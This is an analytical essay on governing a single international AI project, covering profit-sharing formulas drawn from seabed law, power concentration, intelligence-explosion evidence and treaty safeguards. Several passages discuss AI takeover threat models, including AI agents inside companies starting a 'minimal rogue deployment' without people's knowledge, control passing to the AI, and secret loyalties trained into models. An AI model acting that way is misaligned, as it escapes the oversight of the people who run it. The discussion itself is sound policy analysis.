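The closest legal precedent is the deep seabed, parts of which are covered with lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that countries use this wealth mainly for humanity's benefit, with special regard for the poor. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim it, and the International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, manages its minerals on humanity's behalf.

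Article 140 of the convention requires the International Seabed Authority to share the financial benefits equitably, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who are not yet self-governing. The Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021) finds two different ideas in this article. One is that everyone should get the same share because everyone owns the seabed, and the other is that poor countries should get more because they deserve particular consideration. The convention does not explain how to combine the two, or how to measure a country's "interests and needs".

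The Authority's finance committee also had to decide whether countries outside the treaty should get a share. The seabed belongs to them too, but they had paid none of the Authority's costs. The committee worked on the assumption that only members would share. MacAskill's plan is more generous to outsiders, perhaps because a country that ignores an AI ban could do more harm than one that stays out of seabed mining.

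The committee considered three formulas. The original one multiplies each state's share of the members' population by the average income of all members divided by the state's own income per person, and then scales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. This is the need rule from the three-state example. A second version adds a minimum and a maximum share. The third, known as the geometric mean, takes the square root of each state's result before scaling:

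share of state *i* = √(*P*ᵢ × *G* / *G*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of the same expression for all states

Here *P*ᵢ is the state's share of the population, *G*ᵢ is its income per person and *G* is the average income. The square root shrinks the differences between large and small results.

| Member | Share of members' population | Income per person | Original formula | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
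| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 5.90% | 3.34% |
| Pakistan | 3.19% | $1,535 | 5.38% | 3.18% |
| Tuvalu | less than 0.01% | $5,475 | less than 0.001% | 0.0125% |

The committee found that the geometric mean produced the least inequality and the most social welfare. But it tested the formulas on states' shares, and the result for people is very different. Dividing a state's share by its population gives a payment per person proportional to 1/√(*P*ᵢ × *G*ᵢ), where *P*ᵢ × *G*ᵢ is the size of the state's economy. The formula therefore favours people in small economies, who are not necessarily poor.

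If the Authority had $500 million to share, India would get about $36 million, or less than 3 cents per person, while Tuvalu would get $62,500, or nearly $6 per person. Each Tuvaluan would receive about 200 times as much as each Indian, despite having almost three times the income. Under the original formula, each Indian would receive almost three times as much as each Tuvaluan.

The same thing happens to the three imaginary states. The geometric mean divides the 100 units roughly 89/9/2. People in A and B would get about $99 each, because the two economies are the same size, and people in C, the richest country, would get $172.

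These sums are small. *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, Cooper's consultant report for the Authority, cites a model in which one mine would bring in an average of $90 million to $105 million a year. The Authority would first deduct its running costs, now about $13.5 million a year. It must also compensate developing countries whose mines lose business to seabed mining. At the Authority's July 2026 meeting, the campaign group Oceans North cited consultants who thought this compensation would leave nothing to share, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax. An AI project would face similar claims from countries whose call centres it put out of business.

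Cooper calculates what members would get if $250 million were left after these deductions. India would receive $40.8 million. Belize and Singapore would each receive the minimum share of $28,788, although Singapore's income per person is about thirteen times Belize's. Cooper labels the figures as the geometric mean, but they match the original formula with a minimum and a maximum.

Because such payments would achieve so little, the International Seabed Authority has been considering a Common Heritage Fund that would pay for ocean research and training instead. This would also do more for future generations, who own the seabed as much as people alive today do. The draft financial rules in its *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2024) list what the fund could pay for but leave the size of the fund's board blank.

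Under Cooper's version, each state would have a maximum amount based on population, income and vulnerability to shocks, and would have to submit a suitable project to get any of it. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, objected at the July meeting that applying for a grant could feel very different from receiving one's own property. This is a good objection, because an owner doesn't normally have to write a proposal to collect a dividend.

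Members have still not adopted a formula, 44 years after the convention. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) records that in July the committee was still discussing whether to distribute the money directly. The committee agreed to use the 2024 draft rules as the basis for further work. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *A field of manganese nodules* (2026) reports that Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina wanted to keep considering other methods. The members will return to the subject at next year's session.

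The lack of anything to divide partly excuses the delay. Commercial mining has not begun, members are still negotiating the rules for it, and 46 countries want a pause or a ban. Governments rarely hurry to agree on how to share money that may never exist. Agreement could also be easier now, while nobody has profits to defend, but the Authority's members have not managed to take advantage of this.

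Meanwhile, a country outside the treaty may start mining without its members. The United States never joined the convention, even after a 1994 agreement removed some terms rich countries disliked. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied for an American permit to mine in international waters and expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Authority's secretary-general has said that mining without its approval would break international law. If the company mines anyway, the rest of humanity may get none of the proceeds, whichever formula the members choose. An AI treaty that left out the leading developer would have the same weakness.

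### Shares that reach governments but not people

All these rules give the money to governments. Suppose the project divides its 100 units equally per person and sends $90 billion to A. If A's rulers and their friends, who make up 1 per cent of the population, keep half of it, they get $5,000 each. Everyone else gets about $50, half of what people in B receive if their government passes on the full amount.

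Such losses are common where a government has a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. Oil gave Equatorial Guinea one of the highest average incomes in Africa, while many of its people remained poor. In 2017 a French court convicted the president's son, who was also the vice-president, of embezzling public money.

Large payments can also make bad government more likely. Pogge's complaint about oil would apply to the project, because anyone who seized power would also gain control of the country's share, which would probably make coups more attractive. For a poor country of 100 million people, the reserved equity in MacAskill's draft would be worth almost $900 million a year if the project made $1 trillion.

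The Seabed Authority has not solved this problem. Its finance committee doubted in 2021 that it could ensure that money meant for peoples without self-government reached them. Cooper notes that direct payments would be simple for the Authority but would leave most of the risk of misuse in the recipient countries. In July 2026 the committee discussed setting conditions on how governments spend the money.

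Conditions could help, for example if the project paid only governments that published their accounts. But such conditions would also give the project power over its members' budgets, and Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies they don't want. A government might reasonably ask why it had to justify how it spent its share when the United States did not.

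The project could instead pay people directly, as Alaska has done since 1982 with part of the income from its oil fund. Most participants in the survey mentioned earlier wanted a global AI fund to do this. Direct payment would be harder in poor countries, since about 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity, and they are often those who most need the money. The project would also need governments' permission, which would be hardest to get from the governments most likely to steal the money.

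If the project refused to pay a dictator, his subjects would lose their share because of a government they did not choose. The project could hold the money in trust for them, with interest, until the government changed, but a 70-year-old woman in Equatorial Guinea might not live to collect it.

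## How one project concentrates power

Any formula for dividing the project's profits works only while the people who control the project keep to it. Their freedom to break it depends on how concentrated power is, meaning how far a few people can impose their will on many without effective checks.

Centralisation only means that one body makes decisions that several could have made. The agency Eurocontrol assigns take-off slots across most of Europe when the skies are busy, but its staff can't use the slots to rule anyone. A monopolist is the only seller in a market. A town's only water company might overcharge its customers, but a regulator can cap its prices and a court can fine it. A single global AI project would be both centralised and a monopoly by design. It would also concentrate power if nobody could stop the people running it.

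*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a related idea, the singleton, as a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level. Such a decision-maker could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside. A world republic whose eight billion citizens could really vote out their rulers would be a singleton, but it would not concentrate power. Power can also be concentrated without a singleton, as it was in Stalin's Soviet Union, which other states could resist.

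### The argument that the project would become a world government

In Forethought's note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world without anyone having planned it. They assume that developers can align AI. The argument then runs:

1. The project's governing board has final authority over how its AI behaves.
2. An intelligence explosion soon turns that AI into superintelligence.
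3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other actors, unless somebody checks it quickly.
4. So the project decides what happens to the world next.

The board could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a project in this position might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. They call this speculative and think it depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders during it.

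The claim about the board is formally true, but in practice a board depends on engineers to carry out its orders and tell it the truth. Nobody can yet reliably train an AI to follow written instructions in every situation, either. Control might therefore pass to the staff or to the AI. That would matter a great deal to the members, but people outside the project would be no better off.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

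The best evidence on a possible intelligence explosion is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

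The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

A doubled pace is not yet an explosion, because if the pace stayed at double, ten years of progress at the old rate would still take five years. But if the pace doubled again each time AI made another year's worth of progress at the old rate, the first year's worth would take six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and all ten just under a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that on a simple extrapolation of this kind, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take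 part in the assessment.

Cotra also calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must triple for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these are equally important, output is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling output with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the figure at roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

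The same formula implies that a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up the search for better algorithms only tenfold, unless the developer also had more chips for experiments. An intelligence explosion would therefore favour whoever had the most chips, and under the treaty that would be the project.

Evidence of acceleration also comes from outside Anthropic. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if people did all the research behind it, so this finding is better evidence of faster progress than of an intelligence explosion.

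Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the automation of AI research seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. If AI can run experiments but not choose which ones are worth running, the need for human judgement will slow research down. Still, the results of such tests go out of date quickly, and an intelligence explosion now looks considerably more likely than it did a year ago.

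### Whether the lead would be decisive

At present, a developer's lead doesn't last long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best models that anyone can download with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of task that models can complete and put the gap at about 4.4 months. The real gap is probably longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

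A three-month lead is small if progress is steady, but it could be enormous if the pace keeps doubling. The table uses the example above and adds a follower that repeats the leader's progress three months later.

| Months since the leader began | Leader's progress, in old years | Follower's progress, in old years | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
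| Just under 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

A follower might do better than this by stealing or copying the leader's methods, but the treaty would ban followers altogether. The three-month gap is a result of competition, which a single project would end. So Raschka's figures are good evidence that no developer has a decisive lead today, but they are little help in estimating the lead a project would have after several years of an effective ban.

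Kapoor and colleagues would still doubt that a lead in ability means control of the world. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects. An AI might discover drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a smaller example in which an AI model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently on the results.

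This is convincing about the economy but less so about a seizure of power. A drug company waits for approval because the regulator can punish it, but a project trying to take over a rival's computers wouldn't wait for approval. It would still face physical obstacles, since robots have to be built in factories, and a nuclear submarine under the Atlantic is hard to find and harder to disarm. Those obstacles might give other countries months or years to respond, and the argument that one project could seize power fails if they respond in time.

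Their ability to do so depends on who built the AI. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. No higher authority can do this to a government, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply its chip factories unless it gave them access to its AI. A coalition would be harder to threaten because it would have more military power than any one member, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer hostile countries outside to resist the project.

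MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the prospect of a world government could drive countries still excluded from the project to steal the models, cut corners on safety in a race of their own, or bomb the project. If these countries acted quickly enough to prevent the project from gaining a decisive advantage, they might do so by going to war.

### What merging projects adds

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Hadshar and her colleague Tom Davidson updated in 2025, examines the effects of a smaller merger, in which the West would combine its competing AGI projects into one closely tied to the US government. Most of the ways this would concentrate power would also apply to a global project, though not all to the same degree.

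A merger removes the rivals who are best placed to expose misconduct. Rivals also give a developer a reason to prove to its customers that its AI serves them rather than the developer. A Western merger, unlike a global ban, would at least leave Chinese laboratories free to study and criticise the Western models.

Independent evaluators could do some of this work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could assess this because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published. The project would have the same power over its evaluators, and it would have no competitor that could win customers by being more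 open.

Without competitors, a project also has less reason to sell its best AI widely or cheaply, which increases its power over everyone else. Suppose that AI lets each of the project's 1,000 staff do the work of 100 people, while the older AI on sale outside lets each user do the work of 10. The staff could match the output of 10,000 outsiders, compared with only 1,000 if everybody had the same AI. Member states might insist on access for their own citizens, but countries outside the project would have nobody to insist on their behalf.

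A single project would also have closer ties to one government. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is only one American president, so a single project would get more of the president's attention than each of several would. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and it and the government would become less independent of each other. Shared control weakens this mechanism more than the others, because a director who answers to the Canadian, Japanese and German governments as well as the American one can't easily be used by one president. The benefit is smaller if all the data centres are in one country and its citizens hold most of the senior jobs.

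Finally, a merger makes it easier to hide a secret loyalty, a trained tendency to serve a particular person that appears only when he needs it, because fewer independent experts would be looking for it. Having several governments involved could be better than having one. For example, if nine members each send a team of inspectors, and each team has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the loyalty, at least one team will find it 96 per cent of the time. But if the project gives every team the same limited set of tests, they will probably all miss the same things, and the chance falls back towards 30 per cent.

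Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to limit a single project's power. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and rules could bar it from buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. They consider these protections weaker than competition, because a project can reverse a policy, while a company that stops competing loses its customers. They have seen no plan that would clearly stop a project from ignoring its limits once it became powerful enough.

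Their best guess is that a Western merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that this is very uncertain. It depends partly on their view that misaligned AI has a less than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. People who agree about how a merger would affect power could still disagree about whether to merge if they disagree about that risk. Suppose that merging would prevent a fifth of the risk from misaligned AI but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 10 per cent should oppose the merger, because it would reduce that risk by only 2 points. Someone who puts it at 40 per cent should support the merger, because it would reduce the risk by 8 points.

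A merger also makes less difference if power would become concentrated anyway, for instance because training costs grow until only one developer can afford them. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs would usually leave room for more than one developer. If training an AGI cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two developers could split the market and each make a $25 billion profit. They take more seriously the possibility that one developer gets far ahead in an intelligence explosion. One of their remedies is to require the leader to sell slightly weaker models to other AGI projects. This remedy wouldn't work with a global project, because the ban would leave no other projects to buy the models.

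Spreading power as widely as possible is also dangerous. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies need a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to restrain it. AGI could help governments watch and control everybody, or it could arm private groups that no government can control. A single project protects mainly against such groups, and may make the state too strong in the process.

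### Governments that watch one another

Supporters of an international project accept that it would be very powerful, but expect its members to restrain one another. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if one government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. They see a private company as much more dangerous in this respect. An AI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make him an autocrat. One that obeyed the company's board would be only somewhat safer, because the chief executive might deceive the directors or persuade them to join him. Even if he did neither, power would belong to the company's largest shareholders.

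When a member of an international organisation turns authoritarian, the other members sometimes resist, with mixed results. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, other members of the Council of Europe, which promotes democracy and human rights, moved to expel it. Greece withdrew in December 1969 before they could vote, and the officers stayed in power until 1974. Losing access to the world's best AI would be a much heavier penalty than losing membership of the Council, but the other members could impose it only if they controlled the AI.

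A dominant member might prevent that. A country with most of the votes can make ordinary decisions alone, and a country that hosts the data centres may be able to get its way without a majority. If all the project's machines were in Texas and American soldiers guarded them, the other members could pass a resolution cutting off the United States, but they would need Americans to carry it out.

Leaders might also cooperate against their own citizens. From 1975, the military governments of Chile, Argentina, Uruguay and several neighbours ran Operation Condor, helping one another track down and kill political exiles. Each government could help the others because some of their opponents had fled to its territory. Democratic leaders are less likely to go so far, but they too have journalists and opposition parties they would like to know more about. If a project's members agreed to share the information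 its AI gathered about one another's citizens, the arrangement could satisfy all the governments while making each of them harder to vote out.

Staff can take control from the people meant to supervise them. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years under eight presidents, some of whom were afraid to dismiss him, partly because of what he might have in his files. The project's director would know far more than Hoover did, and the board members would be busy politicians or their delegates. Suspicion between member countries might not help much, because a Japanese delegate watching for American abuses could easily overlook a group of engineers from five countries working together.

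### Coups with very few conspirators

Recent work on AI-enabled coups explains why such a small group could be dangerous. A coup has usually needed many people, some of whom may refuse to take part, as soldiers in Manila refused to fire in 1986. AI systems that could plan the operation, run surveillance and control weapons would replace many of the people who might have refused.

If each conspirator has a 1 per cent chance of giving the plot away, the chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 does so is about 1 in 23,000. In a group of 20, it is 82 per cent. Both figures are crude, because real conspirators choose people they trust, but a smaller group is still much more likely to keep the secret.

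Hadshar and Davidson think a single project makes such a coup easier, because its leaders can more easily keep the strongest systems to themselves and build a secret loyalty into them, and there would be fewer independent centres of power to resist them. All of this would apply to a global project, although the other members' armies would remain an obstacle until the AI was strong enough to defeat them.

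The AI itself might also take control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This is a long way from taking over a company, let alone the world, but governments can't remove the threat by watching one another, especially if they rely on the project's AI to do it.

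### Kant's objection to a world state

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that separate states, though always at risk of war, were better than one power absorbing the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Rawls later relied on Kant when he rejected a world government in *The Law of Peoples*.

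Scholars disagree about how far Kant's objection goes. On the usual reading, he wanted only a voluntary league that states could leave when they liked. Others point out that he was attacking a world monarchy formed by one state absorbing the rest, and argue that he would have accepted a federation with the power to enforce its laws if states joined it freely. A project that began with a treaty among willing democracies might meet that condition, which would be harder to meet if the project began with an embargo on everyone who refused to sign.

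Kant expected a world state to become despotic and then collapse into anarchy, partly because a ruler in eighteenth-century Paris could not closely supervise a village in Peru. Superintelligent AI officials could supervise every village at once. That would make anarchy less likely, but the despotism could last much longer.

Separate states also give people somewhere to go. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled, and the ruler of Brandenburg invited them to settle in his lands. Under a world government, they would have had nowhere to flee and no foreign example of Catholics and Protestants living together.

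The project's members would keep their own courts, taxes and police, so its treaty would not create a world state. Kant's objection applies fully only if MacAskill and Hadshar are right about where the project would lead. Kant was also comparing despotism with the wars of his own time. Someone who expects the alternative to be a war between superintelligences might reasonably accept a risk of despotism that Kant would not.

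### What a share is worth without power

The treaty's other promises all depend on how concentrated power becomes. A vote means little if another member's soldiers guard the data centre, and retraining the AI can undo a specification that took years to negotiate. A country's share of the profits is similarly insecure.

Suppose a treaty promises a country $100 million a year for 30 years, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that whoever controls the project stops the payments for good. The country can then expect to receive about $1.5 billion, half of what the treaty promises. A guaranteed $50 million a year would be worth about as much. A poor country negotiating with the project might therefore be wise to accept a smaller share in return for some real power to protect that share. Even if the payments never stopped, the country would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the project.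 The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind.

In 1956 the British government owned 44 per cent of the shares in the Suez Canal Company, and French investors owned most of the rest. Their shares gave them no way to stop Egypt from nationalising the company that July and running the canal itself. Egypt agreed to compensate them two years later, partly because Western governments had frozen its money abroad. Shareholders in a project with superintelligence might have no such leverage, because the project might not need anything they could freeze.

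## Whether members could rely on the project's promises

Countries that joined a single global project would have to meet most of their obligations at the start. They would close their own frontier laboratories, send chips and engineers, and help pay for the data centres. The project would meet most of its obligations later, once it had profits to share and a powerful system to restrain. By then the project, or its strongest member, might no longer need the others. Members would therefore want a credible commitment, meaning a promise they could rely on because breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever broke it.

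### A promise in two stages

Suppose the United States asks its allies to join a project and promises them 40 per cent of what it produces. The allies first decide whether to join. If they do, the project builds superintelligence, and the United States then decides whether to give them their share.

| What happens | United States gets | Allies get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The allies stay out | 50 | 15 |
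| The allies join and the United States pays | 60 | 40 |
| The allies join and the United States doesn't pay | 100 | 0 |

Once the project has succeeded, the United States gets 60 by paying and 100 by refusing. If the allies expect it to care only about these numbers, they will stay out. The United States then gets 50, less than the 60 it would have had if it could not break its word. So even the strongest member can gain from safeguards that prevent it from breaking its promises.

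American leaders might intend to pay, but a different president may be in office when the payment is due. The allies should take the risk if they think the chance of payment is above 37.5 per cent, since 37.5 per cent of 40 is 15.

A penalty of more than 40 would also change the result. The allies could impose one today by withholding the machines that make advanced chips. But suppose the United States would lose 60 if they did this now, and only 5 after a superintelligence had designed replacements. The penalty would then be too small to change the result by the time any payment was due.

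A smaller promise can be worth more than a larger one because it is more likely to be kept. If the allies could still impose a loss of 25 on the United States in the second stage, it would keep a promise of 20, because keeping it would leave the United States with 80 and breaking it would leave 75. The United States could also hand over the 20 in the first stage, in money or in chips on the allies' soil, so the allies wouldn't have to trust it.

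### Data centres and shutdown switches

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to ensure that whoever cheats in the second stage would lose a lot by it. MacAskill's plan would put half the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests something similar for an AI company with shareholders all over the world. A government is less likely to seize a company's assets at home if it can't also seize the ones abroad.

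The American half of the project's computing power would still be very valuable. If the total were tripling every year, losing half of it would set the United States back only about seven and a half months. The other members could use their half to compete only if they had a copy of the model and could run it without American staff. The draft treaty would also allow all the non-American data centres to be in one country, which would be easier to pressure than eight.

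The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Forethought says these guard against the United States taking full control after the project has built AGI, but the plan doesn't specify how many leaders would have to agree. If any one leader could use the switch alone, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or under pressure, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 17 per cent a year. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown by refusing.

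Bostrom describes a way to set the number anywhere in between. Each country holds a secret cryptographic key and uses it to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could stop the machines by staying silent. The United States would need at least three other countries to send messages too if it wanted to keep them running. It couldn't get round the system by cutting the cables, because then no messages would arrive and the machines would stop.

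But the host country physically controls the machines. Its engineers could try to replace the parts that check the messages, perhaps with the AI's help, or the government could secretly build another data centre without a switch. A shutdown also would not disable weapons that the AI had designed and factories had already built.

The switch also protects better against outright seizure than against gradual cheating. Suppose the United States cuts the allies' share from 40 to 10. If the allies shut everything down, they get nothing, so they may prefer to accept the 10. To deter such a cut, they would have to convince the United States beforehand that they would use the switch even if that left them with nothing.

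### Splitting the model's weights

The plan would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, if technically feasible, so that nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret in this way in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One country alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. A rule requiring six of nine countries would use a curve that takes six points to determine. In practice, the members would probably encrypt the weights and divide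 only the key.

With a threshold of six, any four founders could keep a model locked. Six founders could also unlock it without the United States, even though the United States could block its release in a vote. This would give the allies real power, and the United States might refuse to sign because of it.

However, computers ordinarily have to decrypt a model to run it. While the project was using its best model in Texas, the machines there would hold all of it, and someone with enough control over them might copy it. Specialised chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but they have to withstand attacks by the people who own the building. Splitting the weights therefore works best for a model nobody is using, such as one the members have paused because it failed a safety test. Even then, engineers who remembered how they trained it could train another.

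MacAskill's draft treaty would divide the data centres, but it doesn't include the switches or the split weights. A government that signed it as written would be relying mostly on votes to hold the project to its promises.

### Property rights and the supply of chips

Bostrom trusts ordinary property law, which courts and investors have relied on for centuries, more than a new institution designed for AI. An AI company could hold some of its patents and model weights through foreign subsidiaries, as oil and mining companies do to protect themselves in unstable countries. Governments could promise in treaties not to nationalise the company. Politicians and rich families in many countries would also own shares, so they would lose money if a government seized it.

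This last protection is weaker for foreigners. A government could take only the foreign shares and leave its own citizens' shares alone, or even increase them. National security would be the obvious excuse. In 2024 the United States passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. International courts can award compensation but can't collect it by force. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia refused.

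The allies' other protection is their role in the chip supply, which gives them leverage that Intelsat's members lacked. Forethought notes that the United States could escape this leverage by developing its own chip industry or by acquiring enough chips to build AGI. Chips already in the United States would keep working if the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines.

Suppliers could slow this loss of leverage by delivering in stages, making each shipment depend on whether the project had kept its promises. While the project was still growing quickly, missing even one shipment would hurt it. But after the final shipment, suppliers would have nothing left to withhold. The founders also don't include Taiwan, which depends heavily on American weapons and would find it hard to join a boycott of the United States.

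These safeguards would make seizure slower and riskier. They would probably work well against a government that was only tempted to try it, but they are much less reliable against one that already had a superintelligence working for it. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could technically enforce commitments on a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### Intelsat's second treaty

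Members might accept a bad arrangement more easily if they knew it would end. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline for its own replacement, five years after AGI or 2045, but doesn't explain what would happen if the members missed it. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Choosing the committee is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably choose it alone and have some control over when the five years began.

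The idea comes from Intelsat, whose founders signed an interim agreement in 1964 and promised to negotiate a permanent one. Talks opened in February 1969, governments agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, about three years later than planned. The permanent agreement cut the American share of the votes from about 60 per cent to no more than 40. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the satellites, lost that role after a transition that lasted until 1979. Countries could also set up regional systems, which the interim agreement had not allowed, if they followed a set procedure.

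So the leading country did give up its majority, but it had expected to. Everyone in 1964 thought American dominance in satellites would shrink, and the United States accepted less control later in return for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions, such as the type of satellite. Its negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

An intelligence explosion would probably make the leader more dominant over time. In the two-stage game, Intelsat's allies could expect to be stronger in the second stage than in the first, while the members of an AI project might be almost powerless by then. Forethought admits that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance is growing.

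A more hopeful argument is that superintelligence could make its owner so rich that sharing would cost almost nothing by comparison. Bostrom imagines somebody who owns 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1 per cent of them, enough for about ten solar systems for every person alive. He warns that this scenario might never happen, and that people also care about having more than others do. The argument is stronger for money than for votes, because a government can share its wealth and still end up richer, but giving other countries control over its AI means giving up its own.

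A treaty could reduce the American vote automatically, for example to 40 per cent five years after AGI, with no further negotiation. The United States could still ignore this, but it would have to break a clear rule in public, which is harder than letting talks drag on. Letting the whole treaty expire would be more dangerous, because the ban on outside development would end too.

Even a permanent agreement can change once members no longer want it. Intelsat's rules against price discrimination meant that when competition drove down prices in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. Rich countries lost interest in supporting this, especially the United States after the Cold War. Governments lawfully replaced the arrangement without having to break a promise, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

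### Leaving the project

A right to leave would give a dissatisfied member some bargaining power, but it would help the strongest member most. The United States could leave with half the data centres and many of the engineers, while New Zealand would lose its access to the AI and recover little of its investment.

MacAskill's draft has no rule on members leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries generally may not withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless its members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In practice, it would be hard to stop a powerful country from leaving.

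The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that left an AI project could train a frontier model of its own much faster than that if it already had the chips and knew the methods. The project's treaty could require a year's notice, during which the leaving country's data centres stayed off and inspectors remained. It could also keep the ban on frontier training in force after a country left. The remaining members would then have to enforce the ban on a country that had just shown it no longer respected their decisions.

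### How COVAX kept its promise late

Countries recently broke promises about sharing vaccines, a much simpler good than AI. COVAX was set up in 2020 to buy Covid vaccines for the whole world and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that it delivered 957 million, of which contracts reserved a fifth for rich countries. African countries had expected 66 million doses through COVAX in the first half of 2021 and got 18.2 million, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

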